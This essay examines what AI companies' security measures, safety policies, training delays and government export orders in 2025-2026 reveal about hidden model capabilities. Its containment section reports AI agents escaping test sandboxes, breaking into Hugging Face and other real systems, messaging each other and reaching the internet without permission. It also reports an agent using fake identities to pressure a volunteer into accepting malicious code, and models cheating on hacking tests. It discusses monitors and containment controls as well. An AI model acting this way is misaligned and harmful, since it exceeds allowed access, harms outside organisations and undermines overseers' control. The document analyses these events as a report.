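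Tightened security is most reliable as a sign of hidden capabilities when a company restricts access to a project that many of its employees use, leaves similar projects open, and has no known incident or contract that would explain the difference. The restriction makes employees less productive, which a company is unlikely to accept for an ordinary project. Even so, the project could be an unannounced device or a planned merger rather than a more capable model.

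## Security that company policy ties to capability

Several AI companies have published rules that tie tighter security to capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. Twelve developers had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and eleven cover the protection of model weights.

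Policies that tie security to capability provide the strongest case for inferring a capability from a security measure. If a company honestly announces that it is guarding a model more strictly because the model has reached a capability threshold, then the measure is real, the company adopted it because of what it is guarding, and what it is guarding is a capability. Without the announcement, an observer would have to argue for each of those claims.

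The announcement doesn't support the next claim, that no rival has the capability. A threshold depends on what a model can do, whether or not rivals' models can do the same. One common threshold is the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and several companies' models could reach it in the same month.

### What three companies require

The table compares the policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as they stood in December 2025, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of protections that Anthropic introduced in May 2025.

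| Company | Level of ability | Security tied to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": significantly increases existing risks of severe harm | Appropriate security controls while the company is developing the model |
| OpenAI | "Critical": could create a new kind of threat without precedent | Safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels": may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts | Protection of the weights against theft |
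| Anthropic | Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better |
| Anthropic | Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Anthropic | Automates or dramatically speeds up research, including AI research | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical AI development that AI systems search for threats |

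OpenAI's rules matter most for hidden models because they apply before release. If OpenAI suddenly locks down a project, the policy may have required it because of a model that nobody outside the company has seen. But outsiders would see only the lockdown, not the test result behind it, and OpenAI might have had some other reason. Outsiders did not have to guess about Astra, because OpenAI announced in September 2026 that the model had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

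Anthropic has promised a similar disclosure. If it decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misbehavior or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed, it will publish an analysis within 30 days.

Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop routine operations by leading state agencies, for the two higher thresholds in its policy. But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic is reportedly at or just below SL3. It could therefore cross either threshold without the security it recommends, so outsiders can't infer from the lack of that security that its models are less capable.

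A policy can also base security requirements on how a model compares with other companies' models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, requires strong weight security only for models at least as capable as some model that anyone can download. Strict security under that rule would show that a model is at least as capable as a downloadable one, but not that its capabilities are unique.

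### How Anthropic's rules have changed

By the end of 2025, OpenAI was on the second version of its policy and Google DeepMind was on the third. Anthropic's changes are the best documented because it keeps a public log of them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do and a list of more demanding recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

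An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

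The rewrite made security a poorer guide to capability. The old commitment required Anthropic to have matching security for any model above a capability threshold, so an observer who trusted the company could infer from weak security that its models were below that threshold. Now Anthropic can have a very capable model and inadequate security without breaking its policy.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders compromised by a state, from the attackers it had to stop. Previously, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that people who wanted help with a weapon were more likely to get it by tricking a model past its safeguards than by stealing the model, and that few employees would be capable of the theft. The stricter security that a company announces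 may therefore not be designed to stop a spy on its own staff.

In July 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its unredacted risk reports. It had previously shared them with all staff who had regular clearance, but now promises only that at least 200 employees will see them. It explained that some information might be sensitive enough to merit "greater internal compartmentalization," especially as the company grew. Five weeks later it disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic may have wanted fewer employees to know about that model, among other things, but the company's growth alone would be reason enough to restrict access.

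### The ASL-3 activation of May 2025

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes software the company added to monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons. To protect the weights against criminals and other non-state attackers, Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, controlled which software could run on staff computers, and required two people to authorize certain actions.

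Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction, which is the threshold for ASL-3. An outsider might have concluded from the ASL-3 protections that it could. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had fallen well short of the threshold but had improved on some of the tests. Anthropic therefore decided to apply the protections to its next top model whether or not the model turned out to need them, partly to be ready in time and partly to start learning from its mistakes. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic was still evaluating it on the day of release and said it might return to the weaker protections.

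Preparations had begun by October 2024, when Anthropic published a list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3, many of which were already in place. The controls included clearance levels for employees, separate compartments for sensitive assets, office sweeps for listening devices, and decoy files that looked like model weights. Anthropic was preparing for models it had not yet released and that might not need the protection, but anyone who heard about these measures without having read the list could have taken them for signs of a secret breakthrough.

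Precaution weakens the inference because it leads a company to upgrade security for models that turn out to be below the threshold. Suppose 20 of 100 new models are above the threshold. A company that waits for firm proof might upgrade security for 18 of those 20 and for 4 of the 80 below it. A model with upgraded security would then have an 82 percent chance (18 out of 22) of being above the threshold. A company that upgrades security whenever it can't rule out that a model is above the threshold might do so for all 20 and for 40 of the others, which lowers the chance to 33 percent (20 out of 60). These numbers are invented, but any precautionary rule of this kind weakens the inference.

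A cautious policy also makes the lack of a security upgrade more informative. In the example, the cautious company never leaves a dangerous model unprotected, so outsiders could be sure that a model without extra security was below the threshold. The company that waits for proof leaves two dangerous models unprotected. An observer who trusts a cautious company should therefore be reassured if it doesn't upgrade its security, but not very alarmed if it does. This reasoning holds only if the company keeps to its rule and outsiders can tell whether it has upgraded.

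### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, partly because of models it expected to build. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' normal progress. If a normal year brought improvements equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, a doubled year would have to bring the equivalent of 81 times as much (9 × 9).

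*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed. On November 9, the company said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to have met the threshold. In a securities filing the next day, it wrote that the company had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models," not on what it had observed from current ones. Both statements can be true. Read literally, the filing rules out an existing internal model as the basis for the decision, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has no such model.

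Even people with inside access found it hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold. METR studied unpublished company data and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had already crossed it. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, a result Zinner cites. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Outsiders who know only about the company's security measures and access restrictions cannot settle a question this close.

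### The training run that Anthropic postponed

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei said the main purpose of the delay was to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. No safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, caused the delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

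Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff in recent months from the teams that build and run its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research into more capable models.

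The delay shows what Anthropic expected of a model that did not yet exist in November, when nobody could have stolen or tested it. The forecast may have been good, since Anthropic could draw on earlier models and smaller experiments, but outsiders can't check it. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not describe because of Anthropic's redactions.

Two other decisions described in the essay are more direct evidence of what Anthropic's models could already do than a postponed training run is. Rojas reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for catching misuse, and had limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. Anthropic placed these restrictions on finished or nearly finished models because of what those models might do.

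Nolan also mentions rumors from that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Some experts thought them overblown. Five days after the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in their joint statement that they had each found weaknesses in cryptography. Amodei's denial doesn't conflict with this, because a discovery by a company's own researchers is not a security incident. An observer who took the delay as a sign that Anthropic already had a remarkable model would have been right, but would have been wrong to think that Anthropic was alone, since OpenAI had made similar discoveries.

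The delay would have been strong evidence that Anthropic believed it was ahead of all its competitors if the company had made it under one particular commitment in its policy. That commitment applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. The company must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

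Amodei, however, called the delay a proactive decision, which the policy allows at any time, and wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart." The November 10 filing suggests that the first condition may have been met, but his remark makes it unlikely that Anthropic had clear evidence for the second.

### Was the delay costly enough to believe?

Skeptics doubted that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Its shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. If investors reward a company for announcing a delay, companies with nothing to protect have a reason to announce one too.

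The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors had heard the encryption rumors over the same weekend and may have bought because of them. Anthropic also could not have known beforehand how the market would react. It had been a public company for only 11 days, after raising $81 billion in what *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) called the largest initial public offering on record.

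The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had a different objection. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the group's model the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because the company's other research continues. He estimated that the 14-day waiting period would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

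Lifland's estimate is a good reason to doubt that the delay makes the world much safer, but it doesn't measure what Anthropic gives up. A company can lose weeks of sales to a rival with a newer model even if dangerous AI arrives on almost the same date. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race, and it would be half of a three-month gap between two companies.

The suspicion that there was no real delay is harder to answer. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs and would use its computers to refine models it had already pretrained. The timing fits, because Anthropic had released two new models on November 9. Another commenter replied that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. Anthropic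 has also begun working with outside evaluators who are supposed to have nearly the same access as employees, and they could compare the old schedule with the new one. Until someone makes that comparison, the public has only Amodei's word that training was due to start in November.

The announcement had uses besides slowing down. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition of critics said the company was not a safe AI lab. A visible act of restraint was a natural response to this criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases it is forced to act by pressures that aren't obvious.

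The staff transfers are the most convincing evidence. Anthropic would struggle to invent them, because more than 100 people know whether they have changed jobs, and the company loses those people's work on new models while they are away. The transfers and the delay make it believable that Anthropic thought its security was too weak for the model it was about to train. Anthropic had admitted in August that its security was inadequate even for its existing models, so some of this work was overdue.

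The delay is weaker evidence of a lead over rivals, though it is better evidence of one than fingerprint readers, which cost every company about the same. Six weeks is a quarter of a six-month lead but three quarters of a two-month lead, so a company that feels safely ahead can accept the delay more easily. The delay is therefore slight evidence that Anthropic felt ahead. But waiting is also easier for a company if its rivals are slowing down. One of the LessWrong commenters argued that Chinese developers were falling behind and that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic could have paused without losing ground, whether or not it had a lead. Extending the delay in January, with a stronger rival model already on sale, would hurt Anthropic's business much more and be much harder to explain as public relations.

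## Keeping thieves out and keeping a model in

Most security measures that outsiders have noticed at AI companies protect against people such as spies, disloyal employees and arsonists. In 2026 the companies also began to spend heavily on containment, which means stopping a model from acting outside the systems its developer wants it to use. Both kinds of protection involve isolated machines and tighter access, so they can look the same from outside. But only containment shows that a company is worried about what a model could do, since theft protection just shows that it has something worth stealing.

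### Measures against thieves and measures against models

Unauthorized users gained access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model meant only for selected partners, after a chain of breaches at outside suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. This was a failure to keep people out. In a containment failure, the model itself gets into systems it should not reach.

| Measure | Use against theft | Use against a model's own actions |
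|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint scanners, staff vetting, travel limits | Keep out intruders and deter disloyal staff | None |
| Project access only for cleared staff | Limits what any one person can reveal | Little, unless the limits also cover AI agents |
| Sandboxes (sealed environments for running a model's code) | Little | Keep mistakes and attacks inside |
| Software that reads a model's reasoning and interrupts dangerous actions | Little, unless the thief works through the model | Can catch an escape attempt early |
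| Checking that a test has a legitimate solution | None | Removes a reason to look for a way around the test |
| Fewer accounts with standing access to weights | Gives a thief fewer accounts to take over | Gives an agent fewer accounts to misuse |
| Blocking outbound network traffic by default | Makes it harder to send stolen weights out | Makes it harder for a model to reach the internet |

Blocking outbound traffic is the most ambiguous of these, because the network rule is the same whether the company is worried about thieves or about its model getting out. OpenAI reportedly had such a rule by mid-2025, when most people assumed it was meant to stop spies.

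Locking up a model's weights can be ambiguous too. In July 2026 OpenAI deactivated an internal model, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement about Hugging Face. The model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release, and OpenAI quarantined it because it had helped break into another company. Someone who knew only about the restrictions might have thought OpenAI was protecting a prized secret.

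Containment is more directly tied to what a model can do than protection against theft is, because it guards against the model itself. A mediocre model, a chip design or a customer database can each justify strong protection against thieves. But a company has little reason to pay for stronger barriers to contain a weak model, and those barriers are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

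### The summer of 2026

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that copies of the models, working as agents on separate tasks, began leaving messages for one another and reached the internet, although OpenAI had allowed neither in many of these experiments. One internal team noticed in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool had also raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided that a test could continue.

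In July OpenAI gave a set of very hard hacking exercises to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest public model, and the more capable prototype. It switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone's AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company acknowledged its part on July 21.

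The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations, with the first break-in in April. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in.

On July 28 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a similar problem in its own work. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organizations without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Meta disclosed its own incident in August.

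On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It halted internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and was still holding back its largest planned run, which it restarted on August 28. It had also moved staff to security, which fits the reported transfer of a quarter of its production engineers.

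### An effort that began in April

Anthropic gave its own account on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, taken some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The company had also cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

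Anthropic's incidents can't have been the reason it reassigned the engineers. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the engineers had started moving in April, and Anthropic did not discover the incidents until late July. The reassignment looked like a response because news of it came a month after Anthropic disclosed the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* also gave no date for the reassignment and described it together with the pauses in training and testing that did follow the incidents.

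The dates fit Claude Mythos Preview much better. Anthropic opened the model to widespread internal use on February 24. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced it on April 7 and reported that it had already found thousands of serious software flaws. The security effort began in early April, around the time of the announcement and five or six weeks after staff started using the model. Anthropic gives Mythos as one reason for the effort, because the model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its other reasons were the growing number of AI agents working inside the company and how quickly the company was adding computer systems. That growth could have made better security necessary even without Mythos.

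Anthropic also had two accidental leaks just before the effort began. In late March it exposed nearly 3,000 files, including a draft announcement of Mythos, and a few days later it exposed about 500,000 lines of source code, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic blamed the second leak on human error and promised to prevent a repeat. The leaks may have made the effort more urgent, but they don't explain the measures very well, because cutting access to weights and blocking outbound traffic would not stop an employee from publishing the wrong files.

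The timing therefore supports a link between the security effort and Mythos, though some of the support comes from Anthropic's own explanation. Anthropic gave that explanation almost five months later, when it had good reason to show that it had acted before the incidents. By then the model was widely known, so the effort could no longer serve as an early sign of it.

An outsider would have learned more from a much smaller containment measure. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that it would not damage the company's own infrastructure, which it had never done for a model before. In the model's system card, a public document about its abilities and testing, Anthropic explained that early signs during training had suggested a very capable model. If news of the review had leaked in February, readers would have had good reason to expect something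 unusual six weeks before the announcement. News that Anthropic was moving engineers to security would have been harder to interpret.

### Were the companies just careless?

If the incidents happened because people set up tests badly, they may be better evidence about the testers than about the models. Most did not involve an escape. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and machines that should have been offline were connected to the internet. The models got into real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, after Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test).

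Irregular blamed Meta's incident on the same fault and said it involved no sophisticated hacking, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular had also run a test in May in which Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, once by guessing passwords, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026). The testers at AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose.

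OpenAI's agents had to find previously unknown software flaws to get past a barrier, but OpenAI had still been lax. It already used software to monitor models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It later calculated that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper, an assistant professor at Harvard, said the test seemed neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. According to a Financial Times report quoted by The Stack, OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to an incident like this.

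But carelessness alone doesn't break into anything. The number of incidents to expect is roughly:

N × m × a

N is the number of tests, m is the share of tests that leave a route to outside systems open, and a is the chance that a model uses an open route to attack something real. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests and leaves a route open in 1 percent of them, or 1,000. If a weak model attacks something real in one of every 10,000 such tests, the company should expect 0.1 incidents and will probably never see one. If a stronger model does so in one of every 200, the company should expect five incidents, even though it was no more careless.

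AISI had a similar experience. Its testers had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and the institute admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, made the same point about OpenAI in Scientific American, saying that people had run tests like these for years but the models had become more capable.

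The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic found its three only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, so similar incidents with older models may have gone unnoticed.

Whether a model attacks surrounding systems depends on its inclinations as well as its skill. When OpenAI repeated the hacking exercises with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack those systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, although the underlying model was no less skilled. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes another experiment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went after decoy targets in 56 percent of tests. Astra, which is considerably better at hacking, never did. A company's most capable model may therefore cause the fewest incidents.

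The Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence of ability among these cases, because OpenAI had at least tried to close the route. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, called it the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in a hacking operation, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. But security researchers who studied the attack described its techniques as old ones that any capable human team would use, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. The models mainly showed that they could combine security flaws and keep going for days without human direction.

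### Ability without a lead

Like the locks a company adds after catching a spy, OpenAI's two-week training pause is weak evidence of anything new because it followed a known incident. The halt to some work on Astra is better evidence because Astra had no part in the break-in and OpenAI acted on the model's test results. After more testing, the company concluded that Astra met the threshold, partly because the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

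OpenAI now also sets its monitoring rules by ability. It monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. An outsider who learned which rule applied to an unnamed internal model would know roughly how dangerous OpenAI thought its hacking abilities were, but not whether it was good at chemistry.

The same outsider would learn very little about whether OpenAI was ahead. A company has to contain a model that can break out of a test environment even if five competitors have a similar one, but it hardly needs to protect a method from theft if every rival already has it. So containment is better evidence of ability than theft protection is, but worse evidence of a lead.

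Events in 2026 support this. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all got into systems they should not have accessed. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, AISI reported in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. In April, Anthropic predicted that other developers' models would soon have abilities like those of Mythos Preview. In August, OpenAI said it expected other models, including ones that anyone can download, to catch up soon with the models behind its incident. Both companies wanted defenders to hurry, so they may have exaggerated how soon this would happen.

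The order in which companies disclose such problems doesn't show which company is ahead either. Gemini broke into three companies in May, two months before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, but Google didn't confirm this until months later.

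## What closer ties with government indicate

US officials are among the few outsiders who test models from several competing developers before release, so they can sometimes compare what the companies have. An observer might therefore learn about a company's hidden models from how the government treats it. Most of the ties that make the news are poor evidence, though. Companies take on former officials as advisers, hire staff from intelligence and police agencies, and sell to the military, but they would have good reasons to do so even if their models were unremarkable. Government testing, orders and access limits are more promising evidence, because officials may be reacting to a model they have seen.

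### Advisers, recruits and contracts

OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency. In 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include Roy Blunt, a former senator, and David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, according to Constantin. People like these know how foreign spies work, how agencies buy software and whom to call in Washington. A company that wants government customers or a say in regulation will value that knowledge whatever its models can do.

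Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, around the time the company began restricting access to its projects. A company worried about espionage might well both appoint him and restrict access, and he might also have pressed for the restrictions, so the two are not independent signs of a breakthrough.

The hiring of people from intelligence agencies has an even simpler explanation. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Few employers outside government teach people to catch spies, so a company that fears spies has to hire from the agencies that do. A recruit's specialty can matter more than the former employer. If either company had hired a group of codebreakers that autumn, that would have been a better clue to its discoveries about encryption than hiring spy-catchers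 was.

A defense contract is some evidence of capability, since the Pentagon presumably thinks the product is useful. But the Pentagon normally buys models that other customers can buy too, and OpenAI's $200 million contract in 2025 does not indicate what the company was holding back.

Government policy also encourages closer ties. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies and help them secure their most advanced models, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. A company's willingness depends on its politics and customers as well as its models.

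### The directive of June 12, 2026

The best test of whether a government order is evidence of hidden capabilities came that same month. In April, Anthropic had given its Mythos model to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more in consultation with US security agencies. Later it gave the government a list of 111 further organizations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. It then told officials that it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the additions damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before the company's next release.

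That release came on June 9, when Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both run on the same model, but Fable has more safeguards against being used for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of them. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

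The two sides disagree about the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified national security threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

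Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for what he called "certain trusted partners." These were more than 100 American institutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Hours earlier OpenAI had announced a limited preview of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that the government had approved roughly 20 customers to use it.

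| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public | Selected partners | Not yet released |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved US organizations | About 20 approved customers |
| July 1 | Public | Approved US organizations, with more partners to follow | Limited preview |
| July 9 | Public | Selected partners | Public |

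OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the release at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become the norm. In July the company sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions while the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, examined the models. But when a source told Axios that OpenAI had approval for a wider release, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official cited a June 2 executive order that rules out mandatory licensing. Formally, OpenAI's decision to wait was voluntary, but it came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to take its best models offline.

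### Did it cover Anthropic's own staff?

The directive applied to Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists "foreign national Anthropic employees" among the people whose access the company had to suspend. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) interprets the directive the same way. US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, even if the foreigner works for the company that made it. The rules do not count permanent residents as foreign, so the directive probably affected employees on work visas but not those with green cards.

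Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5 but did not mention them when discussing Fable 5. For four days, until the government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, foreign staff could therefore use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5.

When Anthropic suddenly kept some of its researchers away from its strongest models, it was obeying an order about models it had already released, one of them to the general public. To an outsider who had heard only about the restriction, it would have sounded like compartmentalization around a secret.

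### What officials had seen

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If officials had tested those models and found this, their order would be evidence that Anthropic had a capability no rival had. Observers can hardly ever get such evidence from a company's own behavior. Officials did have the chance to study Anthropic's model, since the company worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

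But the report that set off the order showed no unusual ability. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several older and weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts broadly agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks that other public models didn't also pose. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the report itself, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

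Officials also gave reasons that had less to do with the model's abilities. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The Washington Examiner attributes the restrictions to concern that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem. A government may restrict a model because it distrusts the company, even if it would have let a more trusted company sell it.

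The order barred every foreigner, which could make the danger look greater than officials thought it was. They may have made it that broad because the law available to them was export law, which is about foreigners. Mayer Brown doubts that export law covered the case. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

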